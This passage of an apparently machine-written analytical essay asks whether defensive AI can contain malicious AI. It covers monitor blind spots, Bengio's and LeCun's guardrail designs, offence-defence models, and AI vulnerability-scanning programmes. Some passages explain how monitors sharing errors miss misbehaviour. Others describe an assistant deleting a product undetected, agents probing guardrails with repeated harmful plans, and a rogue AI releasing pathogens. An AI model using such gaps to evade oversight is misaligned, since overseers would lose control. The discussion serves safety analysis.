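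The responder could ask a member of staff to approve the riskiest steps, though Astra's behaviour in AISI's simulation is discouraging. A responder that asks to shut down a ward's network at three in the morning may get an out-of-office message, and it mustn't treat that as approval. Engineers can solve this particular problem by requiring a signed approval that the responder can't produce itself. Each such restriction makes the responder safer but slower, and with enough of them it can do little more than raise an alarm.

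The narrow-defender reply therefore works well for the scanner and for a responder with a short list of permitted actions. It doesn't help LeCun's police, which would need broad access and a lot of discretion, and so would have to be much closer to fully aligned.

### Shared faults

Even a narrow and well-behaved defender can fail if it has the same weakness as the system it monitors. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they use similar methods and much of the same public data. Suppose a hospital and a criminal rent the same model. If training has taught it to treat any program with a valid certificate as safe, the hospital's copy will overlook malicious software with a stolen certificate. The criminal can discover this by testing attacks on his own copy.

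Similarity between the attacking and defending AIs can also help the defender. A scanner built on the same model as the attacker will tend to look for weaknesses where the attacker would, so it can find them first. Similarity does more harm when one AI has to notice that another is misbehaving. If training has taught both to put finishing a task ahead of staying within its limits, the monitor may not treat exceeding those limits as misbehavior.

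The obvious remedy is to use several monitors, but this helps much less than people might expect if their faults overlap. Suppose five monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss the same attack is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that half of each monitor's misses lie in a common blind spot. Then 5% of all attacks fall in the blind spot, where every monitor fails. For the other 95% of attacks, each monitor's chance of a miss is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. The chance that all five miss an attack is

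0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁵ ≈ 0.05, or 1 in 20.

An attack is 5,000 times more likely to get through than the hospital thinks. Adding a hundred monitors of the same kind would leave the chance at 1 in 20. Replacing one of the five with a monitor that also misses 10% of attacks but doesn't share the blind spot would reduce it to 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 200. These numbers are invented, and they assume that attacks arrive at random, whereas an attacker who knows about the blind spot will use it every time.

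Nagaraj and Lee derive a related result for monitors whose errors have a common source. Each monitor in their model takes noisy readings of how risky an AI's behaviour is. If each reading has variance σ² and the errors of any two monitors have correlation r, the average of N readings has variance

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N).

The variance never falls below rσ², however large N becomes. If r is one half, five monitors reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of them can reduce it by more than 50%. Five independent monitors would reduce it by 80%. The time needed to detect misbehaviour falls in about the same proportion, because fewer readings are needed when they are less noisy.

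The paper's example is a set of monitors that all read the same log of an AI's actions. One false entry in the log misleads all of them, even if each runs on a different model, so a fifth monitor adds almost nothing. This is a realistic worry because METR found fake entries in some of OpenAI's transcripts.

In this result, shared errors only make detection slower. The blind spot in the hospital example is closer to another of the paper's theorems, on misbehaviour that leaves no trace in anything the monitors measure. Suppose the monitors count the files a programming assistant deletes but don't record which ones. The assistant could switch from deleting scratch files to deleting the company's main product at the same rate, and no number of these monitors would detect the change, so the company would need one that reads the file names.

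A separate chapter deals with many AI agents built on the same model. A fault in that model affects all of them at once, so adding agents doesn't spread the risk the way lending to many unrelated borrowers does for a bank. A compromised agent may also persuade others to go along with it. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the financial system should limit its dependence on any single model before something goes wrong.

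Their theorems about monitoring depend on several assumptions. They assume that:

- risk changes smoothly, with normally distributed noise, apart from a separate and irreversible catastrophe;
- misbehaviour shows up only as a drift in the risk, and changes neither the noise nor the rate of catastrophes;
- an adversary chooses the direction of the drift to make detection as hard as possible;
- the interval between readings doesn't happen to match a natural rhythm in the system and so hide it.

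They also call all their numbers illustrative and say that fitting the model to real systems is still an open problem. The paper shows what happens if monitors share errors, but not how often this happens.

There is a little evidence on how far current models' blind spots overlap. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says that a security firm tested several frontier models as bug-finders, and that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found were missed by every other model. So the other models shared some blind spots, and adding a different model uncovered them. The firm was unnamed and Anthropic was selling Mythos, so we shouldn't rely heavily on the exact figure. It would also help to know how many bugs the other models found that Mythos missed.

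### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio has proposed a defender that doesn't pursue goals. He and several colleagues described this "Scientist AI" in a February 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and a few months later he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. The Scientist AI would only form theories that explain its data and answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. Bengio hopes that a system with no goals would have no reason to deceive anyone or protect itself.

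As a guardrail, the Scientist AI would check what another AI planned to do. Suppose the hospital's responder wants to disconnect a server. The Scientist AI has two theories that fit what it knows. One, with a probability of 90%, is that the server is idle, and disconnecting it would then have a 0.1% chance of hurting a patient. The other, with a probability of 10%, is that it runs the medication pumps, and the chance would then be 60%. The overall chance of harm is

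0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.6 ≈ 6%.

If the hospital's limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the action. A system that used only the most likely theory would have allowed it.

In 2024 Bengio and other researchers had worked out a more cautious version, which he introduced in a blog post called *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. This version multiplies each theory's probability by the harm it predicts, then judges the action only by the theory with the largest result. Here that would be the theory about the pumps, so the guardrail would treat the risk as 60%. Under certain conditions, this method provably won't underestimate the true risk once there is enough data. One condition is that the true theory is among those the system considers. The researchers could guarantee that condition in their experiments, which used a toy gambling machine that sometimes explodes, but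 nobody can guarantee it for a hospital.

The writer Gwern Branwen made a more general objection to such systems in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that agents will be more useful than AIs that only give advice, and that they can learn better because they choose what to try next. Companies would therefore have strong reasons to build agents anyway. This objection is weaker against a guardrail than against a replacement for agents, because a guardrail checks agents that other people have built. But companies still have to accept that it will block some of their agents' useful actions.

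People can also use a good predictor as a planner. Someone could ask the Scientist AI which message would most likely persuade a nurse to reveal a password, and then send that message. The system would serve that person's goal even though it had none of its own. Its owners would have to restrict the questions it answers, which brings back the problem of writing rules without loopholes.

Even if the guardrail's error rate is small, an agent that keeps submitting different harmful plans may eventually get one past it. Limiting the number of attempts would help. So would training the guardrail and the agent on different data, because an agent that shares the guardrail's blind spots may need far fewer tries.

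### LeCun's goal-driven design

LeCun wants to build agents, but with limits they cannot ignore. He set out the design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and later called it "objective-driven AI". The system's world model predicts the results of possible actions, and its cost module scores those results. Before acting, the system searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Engineers hard-wire part of the cost module, so the system cannot change that part through learning.

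Safety limits can work as constraints on this search. If a is a plan and s(a) the situation that the world model predicts it will lead to, the system chooses a to

minimise C(s(a)), subject to g₁(s(a)) ≤ 0, g₂(s(a)) ≤ 0, and so on,

where C measures how far the result is from the goal and each g is a safety limit. For the hospital's responder, C might be the number of infected computers and g₁ the number of patients without a working medication pump. The responder could consider only plans that it predicts will leave every pump running.

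LeCun regards this design as safer than a language model, whose good behaviour comes from training. Users can sometimes word a request so that such a model does what its training was meant to prevent. In LeCun's design, a request cannot remove a constraint, however it is worded, because the system checks each plan against its constraints before acting.

But the system checks only the result its world model predicts. If the model wrongly predicts that a server has nothing to do with the pumps, the plan passes the check and a patient still goes without medication. The search can make such mistakes more likely, since the plans that look best among thousands will often be those whose harm the world model failed to predict. Bengio's guardrail also depends on accurate predictions, but it is at least designed to account for its own uncertainty. LeCun could add a similar safeguard by requiring a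 plan to satisfy the constraints under several different world models.

Bengio's point about loopholes applies to the constraints. A rule that every pump must keep running would be met even if a pump contained the wrong drug. LeCun usually answers that engineers will fix such gaps as they find them. That seems reasonable for a hospital responder, although early mistakes might kill a patient. Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to fix the gaps in a superintelligent system.

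Experiments on the design have mainly tested whether it can plan. In June 2025 LeCun's former team at Meta published V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on over a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it let robot arms pick up and move unfamiliar objects in new places, with success rates of roughly 65–80%. Those are good results for robotics, but a safety constraint that relied on predictions of that quality would fail often. The tests also didn't include any attempts to make the robot break a safety rule.

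LeCun's support for open release creates another problem, because a criminal who downloads a goal-driven model can delete its built-in constraints. The criminal's planner would then be as capable as the hospital's and have more actions to choose from.

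## Whether attack is easier than defence

If a criminal and a hospital have equally capable AI, the outcome depends partly on whether it is harder to break into the hospital's computers or to protect them. The argument that good AI will stop bad AI depends on protection not being too much harder than attack. Scholars of war have studied the same question about armies for decades, and some of their reasoning applies to software, though less of it applies to disease and persuasion.

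### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. Suppose a gang spends £1 million on attacking banks. The balance favours defence if the banks can offset that with £200,000 of extra security, and attack if they need £5 million.

The idea comes from security studies, the academic study of war and military power. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with starting the modern research. Jervis argued in 1978 that states have more reason to fear one another, and to strike first, when attack is easy. Van Evera (1998) concluded in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Governments can also misjudge whether attack is easier than defence. Before the First World War, European leaders failed to see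 how much machine guns and barbed wire had helped defenders.

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes a $3 million army to defeat a $1 million one, the ratio is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the ratio may change as both sides spend more, so a $6 million army wouldn't necessarily defeat a $2 million one. If a country builds a wall along half its border, an invader can go round the end, so doubling the length of the wall may much more than double the protection. France didn't extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

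The balance can also differ between kinds of attack. A country might be hard to invade but easy to hack, so nobody can sensibly say that AI favours attack or defence in general.

### What happens when both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens when attackers and defenders increase their efforts in the same proportion. The question matters because AI can make everyone more productive. If a tool for finding security flaws becomes ten times as productive, it is as though both sides had ten times as many people searching.

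In one model of an invasion, the attacker can mass troops at a few points that the defender can't predict, so the defender has to spread out. Defenders usually have cover, and by an old rule of thumb attackers need about three times as many soldiers at a given point to break through. This is easy when both armies are small, and if both double in size, a larger force gets through. But only so many soldiers can usefully fight in one place. Once the defender has enough to fill most of the border, the attacker can no longer get that advantage anywhere, and further growth on both sides helps the defence.

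Before the Normandy landings in 1944, for example, Allied deception forced Germany to guard many possible landing sites, so the Allies could outnumber the defenders on the beaches they chose. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that if both sides had had much larger forces, Germany could more easily have defended every site it considered plausible.

They show that growth will favour attack first and defence later wherever four conditions hold:

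- a defender who fully covers one point can stop almost any attack there;
- with enough spending, the defender can fully cover every point;
- with less spending, the defender leaves at least one point that the attacker can exploit;
- the attack does real damage if it succeeds at any point, and almost none if it fails everywhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, and each missile that gets past has a 50% chance of striking the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one strike on average, and 100 against 100 produce ten. Equal growth on both sides therefore helps the attacker indefinitely. The ship could reduce the ten strikes to two by firing two interceptors at each missile, but it would then have to outspend the attacker. It probably can't fill the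 sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might manage something similar, since drones can hover, coordinate and deal with several attackers in turn.

### A program with 100 flaws

Their model of software meets all four conditions. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and each side finds each flaw with probability f. The attacker gains from a flaw only by finding one that the defender has missed, which has a probability of f × (1 − f). The expected number of flaws known only to the attacker is therefore

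100 × f × (1 − f).

That comes to 9 when f is 0.1, 25 when f is 0.5, 9 when f is 0.9, and about 1 when f is 0.99. At first the two sides find few flaws and rarely the same ones, so better tools mostly give the attacker more flaws that the defender doesn't know about. Once both sides find more than half of the flaws, the defender's gains matter more, because fewer flaws remain for the attacker to keep secret.

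To get one flaw the defender hasn't found, the attacker has to find 1/(1 − f) flaws on average, where f is now the share the defender has found. That is two flaws if the defender has found half of them, ten if the defender has found 90%, and 100 if the defender has found 99%. So the attacker has to find 50 times as many flaws when f rises from 0.5 to 0.99.

At f = 0.99, the attacker has about one secret flaw on average, and the probability of having at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0099)¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If one flaw is enough to shut down a hospital, each side would have to find about 99.95% of the flaws before the risk of the attacker being able to do so fell to 5%.

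The calculation assumes that the two sides are equally skilled, that nobody adds new flaws, and that the defender repairs each flaw immediately. The last assumption is especially doubtful, because many organisations are slow to install repairs. Suppose the defender repairs only a share r of the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them. The expected number that the attacker can use becomes

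100 × f × (1 − r × f).

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Defender repairs everything it finds | Defender repairs 90% | Defender repairs half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 17 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 11 | 50 |

If the defender repairs no more than half of the vulnerabilities it finds, better tools keep increasing the number the attacker can exploit, however good the tools become. The reassuring half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, that good enough tools favour the defender, then no longer holds.

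Unequal skill can help either side. If the defender finds 90% of 100 flaws and the attacker finds 50%, the attacker can use only 5. If we swap those percentages, the attacker can use 45. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that many firms are in a worse position still, because they rely on old software, employ too few security staff and may not respond when attackers improve. If such a firm still finds only 10% of its flaws while attackers go from finding 10% to 90%, the number of usable flaws rises from 9 to 81.

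New flaws also favour the attacker. Suppose each side has found 99% of the existing flaws, and then an update adds 20 more, of which each side has so far found 10%. The attacker can expect to know of 1.8 more flaws that the defender has missed, which nearly triples the total. AI that writes code quickly could therefore undo some of the good done by AI that checks it.

The formula also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent, although some flaws are easier to find than others. If each side finds 50 easy flaws with a probability of 0.9 and 50 hard ones with a probability of 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the attacker can expect only 9 secret flaws instead of 25. In general the number is

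100 × (f × (1 − f) − v),

where v is the variance of the probability from one flaw to another. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may find the same flaws more often than people do, which would help defenders. They also mention earlier research, which they consider inconclusive, suggesting that attackers seldom rediscover flaws that defenders have found.

They don't predict whether more automation will help attackers or defenders in the short run. In the long run, they expect automation to favour defence decisively if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

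### Pathogens and vaccines

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, and biology probably doesn't meet their conditions. There are too many possible pathogens for anyone to prepare a vaccine against each. Vaccines also take much longer to deploy than software fixes, because people have to test them, manufacture them and agree to take them. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine almost eleven months later. AI could shorten the design stage, but design was already quick compared with the later stages.

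Delay makes an outbreak harder to control because infections multiply. If cases double every four days and nothing slows the spread, one case becomes more than 33 million in 100 days, after 25 doublings. Detecting the outbreak 12 days earlier would let people respond when there were only an eighth as many cases.

AI can already help with some of the attacker's work. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers used a biological AI model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, though the virus infects bacteria rather than people. They also cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards. However, AI designs often fail in the laboratory, and an attacker still needs equipment, materials and practical skill.

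Defenders can act at several stages. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and health agencies can watch for unusual infections. Bengio and colleagues think that using AI to improve detection, vaccines and drugs is likely to be a key part of the defence, especially since current safeguards are limited. They also mention reducing the spread of disease indoors and developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. These measures don't depend on guessing the pathogen in advance, so they come closer to covering every point of attack.

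None of them has to work perfectly. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. Better ventilation cuts transmission by 40%, and masks and the isolation of sick people each cut what remains by 30%. The new number is

3 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.9.

Each case now leads to fewer than one new case, so the outbreak shrinks. These percentages are invented, and isolation would be less effective against a pathogen that spreads before people feel ill.

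### A laboratory trial with beginners

How well AI answers questions about biology does not establish how much it helps an attacker in practice. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts on a written test of troubleshooting virology procedures. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such ability helps beginners in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. They switched off the models' safety classifiers.

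In the group with AI, 5.2% of people completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. On one of the harder tasks, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

This is good evidence that an AI with high scores on biology tests doesn't easily turn a beginner into a skilled laboratory worker, but it is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because the two percentages represent four and five people. If AI had really doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the gap would have had a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so a trial of this size could easily have missed it.

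There were signs of a modest benefit from AI. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But they planned this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, and the range includes no benefit.

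The participants were beginners using models from mid-2025, which are now several generations old. A trained biologist might get much more out of the same models by recognising their mistakes. Even a precise result would show only how much AI helps attackers. To tell whether it favours them over defenders, we would also need to know how much it speeds up the work of people who detect outbreaks and develop vaccines.

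### Persuasion

In persuasion, attackers and defenders do much the same thing. A fraudster may try to talk a pensioner into a fake investment while a bank employee tries to talk her out of it. If AI makes both of them more convincing, it isn't obvious who gains.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are the more worrying result because people gave money rather than just agreeing with an argument. Both a cancer charity and someone pretending to represent one could use the same skill.

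AI can also weaken false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in Science in 2024 that after a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had accepted fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But those people had agreed to take part in a study. Outside a study, people who believe a conspiracy theory are unlikely to ask a chatbot to change their minds.

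Defenders may therefore find it harder to reach people than to convince them. Suppose a false story persuades 50,000 people, and a correction reaches 40% of them and changes the minds of half of that group. The story still has 40,000 believers. Getting the correction to all 50,000 would help more than doubling the share of people it convinces.

Liars may have a further advantage. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a study of nearly 77,000 people, found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. An honest campaigner has to give up some of the extra persuasiveness that a fraudster can keep.

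Detecting AI-written messages is a poor defence against harmful ones. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because it wasn't accurate enough. In OpenAI's tests, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If a tenth of all messages came from AI, about three-quarters of such a detector's warnings would be wrong. Newer detectors may do better, but even a perfect one couldn't tell a fraudster's AI-written message from an honest person's.

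Some defences work without winning the argument or spotting the AI. The bank could hold any large payment to a new recipient for a day, which would give the pensioner time to call her daughter. Even if the fraudster persuaded her to make the payment, the delay would protect her savings unless he could also persuade her to confirm it the next day.

### The case that attackers have the advantage

Attackers choose when and where to strike, and defenders have to stop every attack because a single success is enough. The Irish Republican Army warned Margaret Thatcher's government that "we only have to be lucky once" after its bomb failed to kill her in 1984.

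Attackers can succeed far more often if they know which target is weakest. Suppose a company has ten offices, nine of which stop 99% of attacks while the tenth stops only 70%. An attacker who picks an office at random succeeds about 4% of the time. One who knows which office is weakest and attacks it succeeds 30% of the time, and after five independent attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success.

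In 2024 Bengio used the argument as a further reason to doubt that good AIs will defeat bad ones. He wrote that rogue AIs could choose a form of attack that strongly favours the attacker, and gave biological weapons as his main example. A rogue AI could have a pathogen developed in secret and released without warning, and people would die while defenders looked for a cure. Bengio thinks armies seldom use such weapons mainly because a pathogen can infect the side that released it, and may mutate until that side's cure no longer works. An AI trying to eliminate humanity wouldn't have this reason to hold back.

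He said only that we can't be at all sure the good AIs would defeat a rogue minority, or that people would find countermeasures in time. That casts doubt on LeCun's 2019 prediction that the defending machine would win every time. It doesn't show that catastrophe is likely, because the rogue AI would still have to get laboratory work done without anyone noticing. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that instructing inexperienced helpers would not have been a reliable way to do this in 2025.

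### What defenders have in their favour

Attackers often have to succeed several times as well. They may need to get into a network, find the valuable data, copy it and leave without setting off an alarm. If an attack has ten steps and the defender has a 10% chance of noticing each, the attacker gets through all ten unnoticed only 35% of the time. But noticing an attack only helps if someone acts on it, as OpenAI's handling of the early warnings before the Hugging Face attack showed.

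Defenders are also more numerous and usually better funded. Murphy and Stone cite a projection that organisations would spend $213 billion on cybersecurity in 2025. Some of that spending benefits others, since one company's fix to a widely used program can protect millions of users. But a hospital with two IT staff has far less to spend than Google, and Murphy and Stone expect AI to expose such organisations to many more attacks.

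They reason that skilled criminals are scarce and so ignore many easy targets that aren't worth their time. Suppose a break-in at a small dental practice would bring in £2,000 on average but takes £10,000 worth of skilled work. Nobody attacks it, and the practice concludes that its weak security is good enough. If AI reduces the cost to £500, the practice becomes worth attacking even though nothing about it has changed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes a similar point about expertise, warning that one person with AI might do what used to take a team of experts. Defenders would still outnumber attackers, but a headcount would overstate their advantage.

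The dental practice may respond by improving its security. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* compares fears that the balance between attack and defence will be badly upset with predictions that civilisation would collapse as oil ran out. Expensive oil gave people a reason to find more of it and use less, and frequent attacks likewise give people a reason to buy protection. But Murphy and Stone expect many firms to spend more only after they have suffered substantial damage. A dental practice may be able to tolerate that delay because it can reopen after a bad week, but waiting for substantial damage is a bad way to prepare for a pandemic.

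Maxwell Tabarrok argued that the balance between attack and defence seldom changes much, using a graph of deaths in conflict that shows no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* grants that the lack of a trend is an interesting kind of stability, but objects that deaths don't measure the balance. The objection is strong, because nuclear weapons made it much easier to destroy a city, yet fear of retaliation may have prevented wars and so reduced the number of deaths. A rogue AI, or a criminal nobody can identify, might not fear retaliation in the same way.

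Defenders also have the advantage of knowing their own systems. A hospital can give its AI the source code, a map of the network and a list of every device, and can test its defences openly. An attacker usually has to work much of this out without attracting attention. In the 100-flaw example, this would let the defender find a larger share of the flaws than an equally capable attacker. The advantage is smaller if the hospital runs old software that nobody there understands, and it mostly disappears in biology, where attacker and defender can study the same human body.

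Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools, which makes them hard to adopt in critical sectors that need reliability. A hospital can't use a tool that occasionally disconnects the wrong machine, but a criminal whose tool fails nine times out of ten can try again.

The best reply to the claim that attackers need only one success is that a success doesn't have to be a disaster. Expected damage is

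number of attacks × chance that each succeeds × loss from each success,

so cutting the loss to a tenth is worth as much as stopping nine out of ten successful attacks. A hospital can keep backups that its main network can't alter, separate the pumps from the office computers, and practise working on paper. An intruder who encrypts the appointment system then causes an unpleasant week, and the hospital restores its records without paying a ransom.

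Health authorities can limit an epidemic in much the same way, with stocks of masks, better ventilation and factories ready to make vaccines. These preparations also work against natural outbreaks, so they are worth paying for even if no AI ever attacks anyone. But they have to be in place beforehand, and may not be enough against a pathogen designed to defeat them.

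## AI attack and defence in software

Attackers and defenders already use AI to look for security flaws, so software is the best place to test the argument that good AI will stop bad AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model implies that good enough tools favour defenders, but only if defenders fix most of the flaws they find.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a two-year competition to test whether AI systems could find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted the flaws in open-source programs, favouring those that hospitals and other essential services depend on. Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal in 2024, and seven went on to the final in 2025.

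*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the final worked. Each system ran without human help for about 143 hours, with $85,000 of computing power and $50,000 of access to language models. A team could earn up to two points for proving a flaw was real with an input that made the program crash or misbehave, and up to six for a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw and leaves the program working. Late answers earned less, and teams lost points for inaccurate ones.

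Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA originally announced 77% and 61% because it thought it had planted 70 flaws, and news reports such as CyberScoop's still give those figures. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% and patched 25%. The final covered 54 million lines of code. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152.

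These results combine the work of all seven teams, so they overstate what a company could expect from any one system. They also show that repair was harder than discovery, even when the same system did both. An attacker with access to all seven systems could have found the 11 flaws that the teams discovered but didn't patch.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs. We can't conclude much about the two languages from so few flaws, but systems can clearly score well overall while failing completely on one kind of software.

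### What the planted flaws leave out

The organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, so they could calculate that the teams had found 86% of them. Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so a company that finds 500 can't tell whether it has found most of them. The organisers also based most of the planted flaws on old ones, though they wrote new examples so that the AI models couldn't have seen them in training. A real attacker might find a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of.

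Many of the planted flaws were fairly easy. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, and it found 34 of the 63. They also gave a general coding assistant proof of each flaw, and it correctly patched 33. Some of the patches in these tests passed every automatic check, but two people read them and found that they were wrong.

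Reliability mattered more than ingenuity in the final. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, mainly because its system kept working. The second- and third-placed systems stopped partway through, and another produced over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. Zhang and colleagues think a system that reliably applied the basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

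The competition also had no attackers, and it ended once a team submitted its patch. In practice, a patch doesn't protect a hospital until the program's maintainers accept and publish it and the hospital installs it. Figures from 2026 show how much can go wrong at those stages.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release publicly because it lacked strong enough safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. But the update doesn't give the total number of flaws the partners fixed.

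Anthropic was also scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By May it had found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated as serious. Security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's staff, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and concluded that 90.6% were real flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, puts the totals for flaws of every severity at 1,596 reported and 97 confirmed as patched.

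Those were early figures, and Anthropic expected many more repairs to follow. Garrity checked again in September for the security company VulnCheck, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed, although its dashboard showed 421. By November the ledger listed 217, only 15 more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic added 4,613 findings to the ledger in the same period.

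Anthropic had by then told maintainers about roughly 5,080 of the flaws in its ledger, leaving out duplicates and withdrawn reports, and the ledger marks about 4% of those as fixed. Critics put the repair rate at about 0.6% by comparing the 217 repairs with all 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic had found, which is unfair to the maintainers because they had not yet heard about most of those flaws. Even 4% may be too low, because Anthropic admits that it misses some repairs that maintainers don't announce, and the gap between its dashboard and its ledger suggests that the true number could be twice as high.

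Maintainers also disagree with Anthropic about the quality of the reports. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by 6 November. Of those 34, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six, all of low severity.

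Stenberg's experience can be consistent with Anthropic's figure of 90.6%, because false alarms make up a larger share of reports when there are fewer real problems, as with the insurer's filter. Suppose a scanner checks 1,000 pieces of code, catches 90% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. If 100 pieces are flawed, it produces 90 correct reports and 9 false ones, so 91% are right. If only 10 are flawed, it produces 9 correct reports and about 10 false ones, so fewer than half are right. Maintainers who have already cleaned up their code will find the same scanner less helpful.

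Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a patch and check that the patch doesn't break anything. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By October Anthropic had reviewed by hand only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It then released a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything. This gets the information out faster but, as Garrity complains, leaves maintainers with more of the work.

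In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to how little Anthropic had disclosed. He found something "fishy" in the data and said that Anthropic was in effect asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, since they would help attackers. That doesn't explain why it published two different totals for the flaws that maintainers had repaired.

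### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Its June announcement, *Daybreak* (2026), reports that OpenAI's scanning tool had covered more than 30,000 codebases since March. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and OpenAI says that over 500,000 more had "automatically been determined to be fixed". The smaller number is better evidence because it doesn't rely on software to judge whether the repairs worked. Neither number shows how many of the flaws were serious.

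OpenAI's figures for open-source software are easier to interpret. By the start of November, the programme's web page, *Daybreak*, listed 65 projects, 1,885 findings and 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458. That is 69% of the patches and 24% of the findings, a much better record than the one in Glasswing's ledger. One likely reason is that OpenAI pays security experts to check the findings and prepare patches before the maintainers see them. OpenAI may also have chosen projects with more active maintainers, so we can't be sure the method explains the difference.

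A patch that a maintainer has accepted may not yet be installed on anyone's computer. The clearest example of a completed defence comes from Poland's national cyber agency, CERT Polska, which used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik's internet routers. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that MikroTik released fixes and that the agency confirmed the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. Each router's owner still has to install them.

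AI can also help defenders in ways that don't involve patches. At a bank taking part in Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped staff stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

### AI on the attacking side

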